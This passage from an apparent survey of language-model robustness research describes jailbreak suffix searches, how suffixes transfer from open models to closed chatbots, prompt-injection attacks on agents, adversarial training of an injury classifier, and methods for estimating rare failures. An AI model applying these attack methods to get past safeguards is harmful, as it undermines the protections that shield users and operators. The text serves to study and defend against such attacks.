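The fall from 51.3 to 1.8 percent has a similar limitation, because the attacker reused existing suffixes and didn't adapt to the defence. In a separate experiment, Wertheizer and colleagues reran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 100 requests per model, with full access to the defended weights.

| Model | Success of a new search for each request, undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
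| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 42% | 10% |
| Phi-3-medium | 54% | 42% |

The defence made the search harder on four of the five models, but on Mistral the search still succeeded for 40 percent of requests. The experiment searched for a new suffix for each request, so it doesn't show whether a search over many requests at once would find a universal suffix for the defended model. Wertheizer and colleagues also note that they didn't test an attacker who optimises against the defended model and the second model together.

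Even a complete success would be weak evidence about the cause, because the method changes how the model represents harmful requests instead of adding more of the usual safety training. It also affects more than refusals. The defended models often gave fluent answers without useful content, which human reviewers in the main experiments didn't count as successful attacks.

Another view is that suffixes exploit features that a model has learned from its data and uses in ordinary work, like the word associations behind some of Wallace and colleagues' triggers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on chatbots in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They collected 1,000 harmless questions, had a model rewrite the answers in one format, and searched for a single suffix that would produce that format for any question. One suffix made the model answer in verse, and another made it answer point by point.

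On Llama-2-7B, the verse suffix produced its format on 88.4 percent of new harmless questions, and the list suffix on 87.0 percent. On 520 harmful requests, the list suffix got the model to answer 67.8 percent, while the verse suffix got it to answer none. A suffix found without any harmful examples can therefore defeat refusals, but reliably changing the style of an answer isn't enough to do so.

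Zhao and colleagues then compared the activations just before the answer, using versions of the suffixes made of arbitrary numbers instead of real tokens. These versions showed the same contrast between lists and verse. With the verse suffix, the activations were almost the same as for the request alone (correlation 0.95), while with the list suffix they were closer to those for the suffix alone (correlation 0.78). Ben-Tov and colleagues later found the list suffix's pattern in Gemma, where successful suffixes largely displaced the request.

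Zhao and colleagues also extracted suffixes from harmful answers. Some of these suffixes imposed a recognisable style on answers to harmless questions, such as bullet points, constant repetition or simple computer programs. The researchers suspect that bullet points appear because many harmful answers consist of step-by-step instructions. They could not recognise a style in other suffixes. Those may rely on features that people don't notice, but this is hard to test without a way to identify such features.

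A training experiment provides stronger evidence that list-like answers compete with refusals. After further training on 1,000 harmless answers in list form, Llama-2-7B answered 80.4 percent of harmful requests. It answered 20.2 percent after training on ordinary harmless answers and 14.2 percent after training on verse. All three sets were harmless, so the format must account for much of the difference.

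The two explanations can both be partly right. The verse suffix, which never worked on Llama-2-7B, worked on 66.8 percent of harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a model with weaker safety training. A learned feature may be able to override a refusal only if training has left the refusal weak. Running a universal search on the defended version of Mistral would help separate the explanations. If the search found another suffix that works on most requests, the defence would have blocked the known suffixes without removing what makes universal suffixes possible.

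## Tests of whether a suffix found on one model works on another

An attacker who lacks a chatbot's weights can run Greedy Coordinate Gradient on an open model and paste the resulting suffix into the closed one. The attack transfers only if the same suffix makes both models fail. An open cooking assistant and a rival company's assistant might both decline chess questions, but a suffix that gets the first to answer might have no effect on the second.

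### Four suffixes and 388 requests

Zou and colleagues tested transfer in 2023 with 388 requests that chatbots are supposed to refuse. They ran the universal search twice on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna together, and once on those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. To search on several models at once, the program adds up their losses, just as it does for several requests. Each search produced one suffix, and they made a fourth by joining the three. They tried the suffixes on closed models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Google (PaLM-2) and Anthropic (Claude 1 and Claude 2). The table gives the success rates in percent.

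| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a plain instruction to start by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| With the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 |
| With the three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 38.4 | 1.3 |
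| Any of the four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 2.1 |

The paper reports slightly different numbers elsewhere. Its text gives 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4, and its introduction gives rates of up to 84 percent on these two models.

The suffixes clearly had an effect, since PaLM-2 and Claude 1 refused every request without one. GPT-4 answered 8 percent of the requests without a suffix, so the effect on it is smaller than its raw success rate. The suffixes almost always failed on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspect that a filter in Claude's chat interface, which seemed to screen messages before they reached the model, may have lowered their success on Claude.

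The choice of source models strongly affected success on some targets. Adding Guanaco to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6 to 37.6 percent but slightly lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes into one string raised success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to process the long string and replied with a request for clarification.

### Any success and the best suffix

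In the bottom row of the table, a request counts as broken if at least one of the four suffixes worked. This can make a set of mediocre suffixes look strong. Suppose each of four suffixes works on 30 percent of requests, independently of the others. All four fail on 0.7^4, or about 24 percent, of requests, so at least one works on about 76 percent.

In practice, the suffixes tend to work on the same requests. On GPT-4, three of the four suffixes worked on 34.5, 29.1 and 24.2 percent of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one of these three would have worked on 65 percent of requests, but at least one of the four worked on only 46.9 percent. Some requests evidently resisted every suffix, just as some requests in the Best-of-N experiments needed far more tries than others.

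For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also generated eight answers to each prompt, with tokens chosen partly at random, and counted a success if any of the eight complied. With four suffixes, each request had up to 32 chances to succeed.

How to count successes depends on the question. Someone who wants a single answer and has four suffixes to try needs only one of them to work, but testing whether a suffix is universal requires the success rate of that suffix alone.

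Researchers can also test many suffixes and report the best. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that the best of 50 suffixes found on Llama 2 worked on 92 percent of requests to that model. The same 50 also included suffixes that worked on 86 percent of requests to Mistral, 56 percent to Vicuna and 50 percent to GPT-3.5 Turbo. These figures show that such suffixes exist, but not how well a typical one transfers.

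Picking the best of many suffixes also tends to overstate its success rate, because some suffixes score high by chance. Suppose that 50 suffixes all have a true success rate of 20 percent, and that researchers test each on 25 requests. The best one will more likely than not score 40 percent or higher. With 388 requests per suffix, the best score would typically be only about 25 percent. An attacker who selects a suffix this way also has to test the candidates on the target model, which takes 1,250 queries for 50 suffixes and 25 requests.

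### When a longer search reduces transfer

A suffix with a lower loss on the source model doesn't always work better on other models. In Zou and colleagues' run with four source models, the loss fell steeply during the first half of the search, and success on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on the closed models declined. They interpret this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the search had begun to exploit features of the source models that the closed models did not share.

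Wertheizer and colleagues later saw a similar pattern when they moved suffixes between requests on a single model. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71.3 percent of other requests, while those with a lower loss worked on 46.3 percent. They too suspect overfitting, in this case to the wording of the original request. Judging from their percentages, only three of the 15 suffixes had the higher loss, so this is weak evidence.

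### A re-test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found much less transfer. They searched for suffixes on three sets of source models that Zou and colleagues had used: the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They made three suffixes for each set and reported the average result. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix and treated negative differences as zero. They judged responses with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, instead of checking for refusal phrases.

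This test was easier than the 2023 one in one respect. Meade and colleagues mainly tried the suffixes on the same 25 requests they had used to find them, so only the model was new.

The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B, but not to others, such as OpenChat-3.5. They transferred least well to six models given preference training for safety, which teaches a model to favour the better of several answers. On three of these (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B), the average gain from a suffix was zero. Suffixes transferred more often to models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. Ball and colleagues likewise found that suffixes transfer better from a model that is harder to attack to one that is easier.

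Meade and colleagues also searched for suffixes on the preference-trained models themselves. Suffixes found on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights did not transfer to the version with 13 billion, or the other way round, even though these are two sizes of the same model. Part of the reason may be that the searches went badly. Suffixes found on the larger version raised the attack success rate on that version by only 4 percentage points on average. When the search used both sizes together, two of its three suffixes got no harmful answers from either. A suffix that fails on the model it was found on is a poor test of transfer, but this objection doesn't apply to the Vicuna suffixes, since Vicuna was easy to attack.

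Meade and colleagues point out that the two studies are compatible. Using a check for refusal phrases, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also got rates similar to the earlier ones on four open models. When they repeated the search on Llama-2-7B alone, the best of their three suffixes worked on 59.7 percent of new requests, compared with 84 percent in 2023. The three averaged only 38 percent, so a single search could easily have produced a much weaker result.

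Meade and colleagues conclude that Greedy Coordinate Gradient doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models. They don't claim that no such suffixes exist. They would call a search reliable if most runs produced good suffixes, and transfer consistent if a suffix worked on most other models.

Another of their experiments shows that an ordinary safety test can reveal little about a model's resistance to a search for adversarial prompts. They trained an unfinished version of Llama 2 on answers from the finished chatbot. Across five collections of unsafe requests, the copy gave harmful answers to 0.2 percent of requests on average, and the original gave none. Yet Greedy Coordinate Gradient broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original was much harder to attack.

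### Learning from another model's answers

Zou and colleagues offered one explanation for their high success rate on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models. Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether attacks would then transfer better to those models.

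Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea on open models. They first measured how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

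Angell and colleagues sent 10,329 adversarial prompts to 20 open models and collected ten answers to each. Most of these prompts were disguises or role-play rather than optimised suffixes. The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so high similarity seems to favour transfer without being necessary for it. They also warn that weak judges exaggerate transfer.

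To test whether similarity between models causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate models from other families, using only the imitated models' answers to harmless requests. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to about 59. Existing adversarial prompts then transferred more often to the imitated model in all three pairs, as did new suffixes optimised on the imitator.

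This supports Zou and colleagues' explanation, and it suggests that two models can share failures even if neither learned refusals from the other. But imitation can't fully explain the 2023 results, because suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on Google's PaLM-2, and Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT, not PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues suggest that some transfer may be normal between any language models trained on similar text.

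### Patterns that different models learn from the same data

Models that never saw each other's answers can still learn the same patterns from their training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed this explanation for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any measurable property of a picture that helps predict its label, and they call a feature non-robust if a small change to the picture can make it point to the wrong label. A classifier will learn such features even if people can't see them, because they improve its accuracy.

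The main experiment used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a trained network put it in a different class, and they stored it under that class's label. For instance, they labelled an altered picture of a dog "cat", though it still looked like a dog to a person. They always replaced a given class with the same other class, then trained a new network on the altered images and new labels.

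The new network classified 43.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. Guessing would give 10 percent, and a network that had learned from the visible shapes would do worse than that because it would call dogs cats. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the correct data. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like to a network.

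This would explain transfer, because two networks that rely on the same non-robust features will make the same mistake when someone changes those features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial pictures made for the original network.

They acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that exploit flaws of one classifier instead of patterns in the data. These did not transfer, and a new network could not learn the correct classes from them. A search may find either kind, which could be why a suffix's success on the model it was found on is such a poor predictor of its success on other models.

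The clearest parallel in text is the negative pronouns among Wallace and colleagues' triggers, since any model trained on the same sentences could learn the same shortcut. This explanation is harder to apply to gibberish suffixes.

### Changing the input or the activations

Two models can respond to a text in the same way even if they represent it very differently inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that this is why attacks on the input can transfer while attacks on a model's activations usually don't.

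Suppose an assistant summarises each question with two numbers, (a, b), and answers if a is large enough. A second assistant stores the same numbers in the opposite order, (b, a), and uses the second one to decide. Both respond identically to every question, so a suffix that raises a works equally well on both. But adding (1, 0) directly to the activations raises a in the first assistant and b in the second, and b has no effect on the decision.

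Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights that turns the representation into an output. The second network uses the representation Q^(−1)φ(x) and the weights Q^T w, where Q is an invertible matrix. Q and its inverse cancel, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input, including adversarial ones. But adding the same vector δ to both representations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ), which are generally different.

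If Q is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, the strongest attack of a given size on the first network is as likely to push the other network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its effect on the other network is typically about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of values in the representation, or 1.2 percent for 4,096 values.

Their experiments largely agree. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Changes to the pictures fooled the other classifiers almost as often as they fooled the source classifier, but changes to the activations rarely fooled the others. For language models, they optimised sequences of arbitrary vectors and fed them in where word embeddings normally go. These sequences worked on the source model to varying degrees, but hardly ever on other models.

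The exception was a group of 13 models, consisting of one Llama 3 model and versions of it with some further training. Attacks on activations transferred well within this group. The average cosine similarity between the models' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models, so a given change to the activations probably meant much the same thing in each.

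The proof assumes that both networks give the same output for every possible input, so any input attack that works on one must work on the other. Real models at best agree on most ordinary text, and even then they can respond differently to a string that neither has seen before. In their own experiments, Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on pairs of models that accept both pictures and text, then tried them on 14 others. Success with a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with some sign that models built on the same language model as the source were more vulnerable. A suffix can transfer between models with different internal representations, but only if the models respond alike to that suffix.

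### Models from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent test concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model reads material such as emails and uses tools to carry out tasks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) placed text in that material to make the agent do something its user hadn't requested, such as sending an email. A program checked whether the action had taken place in a simulated environment, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of an answer.

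Hofer and colleagues optimised strings with Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used only strings that had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Target model | Strings for a single task | Universal strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7 | 36.0 |
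| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2 | below 2 |

Transfer was common within the Qwen family, even to a model with almost 60 times as many weights, but rare elsewhere. The universal strings were weaker on the source model and stronger on every other Qwen model. We would expect this if strings that have to work on many tasks rely less on peculiarities of one situation. However, the optimised tokens may not account for all of the success within the family. The injected text also contained the unwanted instruction in plain words, and in two of the four simulated settings this instruction alone worked on about 20 to 25 percent of tasks.

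We also can't infer from a low transfer rate how well a search on the target itself would do. Hofer and colleagues ran two attacks that queried GPT-5 directly, and these succeeded in 4.5 and 4.7 percent of runs. Although these averages were nearly equal, over repeated runs one attack succeeded at least once on about 14 percent of tasks and the other on 30 percent.

Other results from 2026 are mixed for requests that chatbots should refuse. *TAO-Attack (2026)* reports high transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SlotGCG (2026)* and *SALSA (2026)* report that suffixes from smaller open models still transfer well to some newer models. These differences could come from the attacks, the judges or the choice of targets, so they don't establish a trend. The low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are for agent tasks, not for requests that chatbots should refuse.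 The newest closed models in any of these tests date from 2025, so how well suffixes transfer to closed models released since then is still an open question.

### Searching on one model and querying another

Transfer lets an attacker find a suffix on an open source model and use it against a closed one. A universal search can take millions of evaluations, and each one needs a loss that a closed chatbot doesn't reveal. The attacker can run all of them on the open source model, using private hardware. The closed model receives only the finished suffix, attached to one request at a time.

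Transfer weakens defences that depend on noticing repeated attempts. Blocking an account after 20 refusals will stop most Best-of-N attacks on difficult requests, but it won't stop someone whose transferred suffix works on the first or second try. In 2023, at most four tries per request were enough to make GPT-3.5 comply with 86.6 percent of the requests. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives less protection when an attacker can obtain another model that shares its failures.

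Even a transfer rate of 2 percent could be useful to an attacker with many suffixes, depending on how much the requests they work on overlap. If 100 such suffixes succeeded independently, at least one would work on 87 percent of requests. If they all worked on the same requests, the total would stay at 2 percent. The overlap on GPT-4 suggests that real sets of suffixes fall between these extremes, and the attacker would have to query the target to find out where.

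## A story filter with rare natural failures that people found in minutes

Most experiments with adversarial suffixes measure how often an attack works, but not how often the same model fails in ordinary use. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports both for a filter that blocks story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The filter missed two injuries in a test of 100,000 ordinary story passages, but contractors could find a new failure about every 15 minutes.

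### The filter and its threshold

The system receives three sentences from a story and has to add a fourth that doesn't introduce an injury. A language model trained on fan fiction proposes a sentence. A second model, the classifier, scores from 0 to 1 how likely the sentence is to introduce an injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury but gets past the classifier.

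The definition of injury covered anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. It also covered sentences revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. No program could apply this definition reliably, so people labelled all the data.

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the strictest threshold that would leave the stories about as good as before. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences and settled on thresholds of about 0.002, so the system discards any sentence that the classifier gives more than about a 0.2 percent chance of containing an injury. With the final classifier, readers preferred the filtered sentence in 49.4 percent of comparisons (counting ties as half), where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality.

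Because of this caution, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets (the three sentences plus a continuation). This hardly matters here because a story can continue in many ways and the system can try another continuation. A chatbot that refused a quarter of its users' harmless questions would be much less useful.

### Three rounds of adversarial training

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails, adding them to the training data with the correct labels, and retraining the model. If the model also learns to handle similar inputs, each round fixes a group of related failures, not just the ones that were found.

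The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 snippets, a tenth of them injurious. Ziegler and colleagues then collected new examples in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote snippets by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 reworded the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept versions that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
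3. Contractors rewrote injurious snippets with the help of a special tool, which added 4,904 examples.

After each round they trained a new classifier, using the new snippets in place of an equal number of ordinary ones, so a larger training set can't explain any improvement.

The tool let a contractor click on a word and see replacements that fit the sentence, ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score. It also highlighted the words to which the score was most sensitive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient ranks token swaps in a similar way, but here a person chose each swap and had to make sure the text still described an injury.

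In one recorded session, an attacker lowered a snippet's score from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. The score had fallen to 0.066 after 15 minutes, then rose to 0.11 when the attacker added a clause by hand. Several more rounds of replacements brought it just below that classifier's threshold of 0.0021.

### Two measurements of the same classifiers

For the ordinary test, Ziegler and colleagues drew 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. People found injuries in 2,447 of them. For the adversarial test, the researchers measured how long contractors took to find each failure. The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three rounds and gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the times.

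| Measurement | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes per failure, with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes per failure, without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but the ordinary test showed no improvement. The two classifiers shared one of their two misses.

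The comparison is fair only if both tests used the same threshold. Ziegler and colleagues state that the timed attacks with the tool had to beat the strict final threshold, with the displayed score rescaled so that the limit still looked like 0.05 to the contractors. While collecting training examples, the researchers had accepted any injurious snippet that scored below an actual 0.05, which is almost 30 times the final threshold and would have let through snippets that the real filter would block. They don't say this about the smaller experiment without the tool, so the 13 and 26 minutes are the safer figures.

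The ordinary test may have been too small to tell the classifiers apart. Each had only two misses, so one could have failed several times as often as the other in ordinary use without the test showing it. Or their ordinary failure rates may have been about equal, because the training removed failures that ordinary stories rarely trigger. A larger test would help only in the first case. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes a related point about chatbots, where measuring an attacker's computation reveals differences that success rates don't show.

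The baseline was already very reliable by ordinary standards. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that about 3 in 100,000 of its filtered sentences contained an injury, compared with 2.4 percent of unfiltered ones. Someone reading random output would have to check about 33,000 sentences to find one failure. That would take 93 hours at ten seconds per sentence, whereas a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one.

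This contrast somewhat overstates the danger to the whole system. Contractors could edit the continuation as well as the opening, so they could submit text the story-writing model would almost never produce. An attacker who controlled only the opening would also have to get that model to write the injury, which would probably take longer.

The failures were readable English, though sometimes oddly worded. Many only hinted at an injury. In one, a character who has just died sees her smiling father in the afterlife, which implies he is dead too. The tool also took its suggestions from a language model that favours plausible words. Rare failures can therefore be easy to find even when the search has to produce meaningful sentences, and a gibberish filter would probably catch few of them.

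### The authors' reassessment

There was some evidence that training had shrunk the failure region. The final classifier blocked most of the snippets that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining failures were old ones that training had not fixed.

A few months after the first report, lead author Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that, as far as its makers could tell, never produced an injury. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training hadn't reduced their rate. He also regretted that the team's original announcement had been too positive.

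He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. Contractors often reused simple tactics, and text rewritten with the tool has recognisable patterns. A classifier can learn to flag such text without getting any better at detecting injuries. The longer times without the tool don't rule this out, because the training data also included handwritten attacks.

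A follow-up check suggests that the classifier had learned little from these examples. With the threshold raised to 0.5, it labelled more than 99 percent of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most described injuries. Its resistance to such text evidently depended on the very low threshold.

Serious failures also remained. With the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character clearly dies on the spot. The classifier gave it a 0.1 percent probability of injury, low enough to pass. Training had included few failures like this because the contractors' instructions rewarded low scores rather than severe injuries, so they wrote mostly borderline cases.

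In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the death when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model. He argued that the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking a given model with the same tools.

dmz didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work. The classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and the team had retrained it only a few times. He recommended retraining after many small batches of attacks, so that contractors would have to keep finding new tactics, and paying for the most serious failures. Redwood also worked on the theory of a relaxed version of adversarial training, in which an attacker may describe a failure without constructing the exact input. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt,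 in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, that work "didn't go anywhere".

### Adversarial training since 2022

Later experiments achieved much larger gains against known attacks. Howe and colleagues kept training their classifiers against the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack until its success rate fell below 5 percent at every model size, usually without harming accuracy on ordinary text. But the training attacks all put their tokens at the end of the text, and no model of any size reliably resisted attacks that put them at the beginning.

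*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses these data to calculate how much adversarial training is needed to lower the attack's success rate on a spam classifier to 10 percent. The smallest model, with 7.6 million weights, needed about 0.3 percent of its pre-training computation, while the largest, with 2.6 billion, needed about 0.03 percent. This share fell as models grew, although differences in the training schedule may have inflated it for small models. The choice of attack used in training mattered more. After training against random tokens alone, no model reached the 10 percent target on any of four tasks.

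Chatbots have a similar problem with unfamiliar attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on two open models, using 100 requests that the models should refuse and five kinds of attack. Models trained with earlier methods resisted Greedy Coordinate Gradient on at least 91 percent of requests. But at least one of the five attacks worked on 75 to 94 percent of requests, mainly because of an attack that uses natural-sounding prompts written by another model.

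Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods protect only against prompts close to a limited set of training prompts, which leaves out most of the ways people could phrase a request. Their method generates many varied prompts and trains the model to resist small changes to its internal representation of each. The share of requests for which at least one attack worked fell to 36 percent on Llama-3-8B and 18 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. Both parts of the method were necessary on Llama-3-8B. After training without the small changes, random variations of a prompt still succeeded on 88 percent of requests.

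The hardest attack in this test used the same kind of prompt generator as the new training method, though on different requests, so some of the gain may come from training on that generator's style, as dmz suspected of the injury classifier. The training also made the models less helpful. Llama-3-8B went from answering 66 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous to 46 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B went from 75 to 46 percent. Earlier adversarial training methods had a similar effect.

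*MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model together, so the defender keeps facing attacks aimed at its latest version, much as dmz had recommended. On one safety test, the attack success rate for a model with seven billion weights fell from 36.5 to 2.3 percent, reportedly without excessive refusals. *CHASE* (2026) also trains against attacks that a model discovers by trial and error, and reports that the protection extends to other kinds of attack. However, the defended model too often refused harmless requests involving fiction and role-play, because many attacks use the same framing.

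## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe

Redwood Research's test of about 100,000 ordinary snippets found only two misses by each classifier. If a system failed a thousand times less often, the same test would almost certainly find none, and its developers would need another way to estimate the natural probability of failure. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish this task, estimation, from exploration, the study of what the rare events are like. They describe work on both as "still in its infancy" for language models.

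Plain sampling estimates the probability of failure by running the model on n random inputs and counting the failures. If the true probability is p, the estimate's relative error is typically about 1/√(np). Estimating a probability of 10^(−10) to within 10 percent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 10^12 runs. With far fewer runs, the tester will almost certainly see no failures, whether p is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). The tester can then conclude only that p is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

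### A benchmark with known answers

To compare estimation methods, Wu and Hilton needed rare events whose true probabilities they could check. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and defined the event as the model choosing a particular next token. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and fragments of Python code, sampling each token independently of the others.

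For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They selected up to 256 target tokens that had appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. Each estimation method could use roughly 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the new one, then

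Pr[failure under p] = average over draws from q of [p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise].

Suppose the cooking assistant receives five-word messages, with each word drawn from 100 equally likely words, and fails only if all five words are "rook". The probability of failure is 100^(−5), or 10^(−10). A tester instead samples messages in which each word has a 1/2 chance of being "rook". On average, one message in 32 is then a failure, so 1,000 messages contain about 31 failures. Each failure has a weight of 10^(−10) × 32 = 3.2 × 10^(−9). Adding up the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives about 10^(−10), which matches the true probability.

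Now suppose the assistant also fails on a message of five "bishops", which doubles the true probability of failure. The tester's distribution produces that message only about three times in a trillion, less often than the original distribution does. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss it and still give an estimate of 10^(−10), with no sign of a problem. The method is still correct on average over repeated tests, but only because about one test in 300 million would include the bishops and return an estimate of 0.03, which is far too high.

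Wu and Hilton tried two ways of constructing q. Both rely on the target token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes its probability. One method makes tokens more frequent if the gradient suggests that they raise this logit. It still draws each token independently, so it can't favour combinations that work only together. The other method chooses q(x) proportional to

p(x) × exp(logit of t / T),

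where T is a constant that controls how strongly the method favours promising inputs. To draw from this distribution, it takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time with the help of gradients. Wu and Hilton adapted these replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Their version accepts or rejects each replacement by a rule that makes inputs appear in the proportions given by q, so they can compute the weights.

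### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it never draws a failing input. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to estimate the probability without finding one. They collected the model's last activations before its output on 65,536 ordinary random inputs and split each activation into its component along one well-chosen direction and the remainder. They then combined every component with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token.

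For example, a failure might require both parts to take unusual values that each occur once in 10,000 runs. If the two values are independent, the failure has a probability of 10^(−8). The 65,536 runs contain six or seven examples of each unusual value, but almost certainly no run with both. Recombining the parts produces about 43 failures among 4.3 billion combinations, which gives the correct probability of 10^(−8). If the failure depends on only one of the parts, recombination is no better than plain sampling.

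A simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimated the probability from the curve's tail.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate e of the true probability p by the loss p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

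| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. The random walk had its clearest advantage on the largest model, where Wu and Hilton believe interactions between tokens matter more. Even so, a loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The recombination method improved with many more samples but still did worse than importance sampling. Its assumption of independence was evidently wrong enough to hurt its estimates.

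### Estimating without finding a failure

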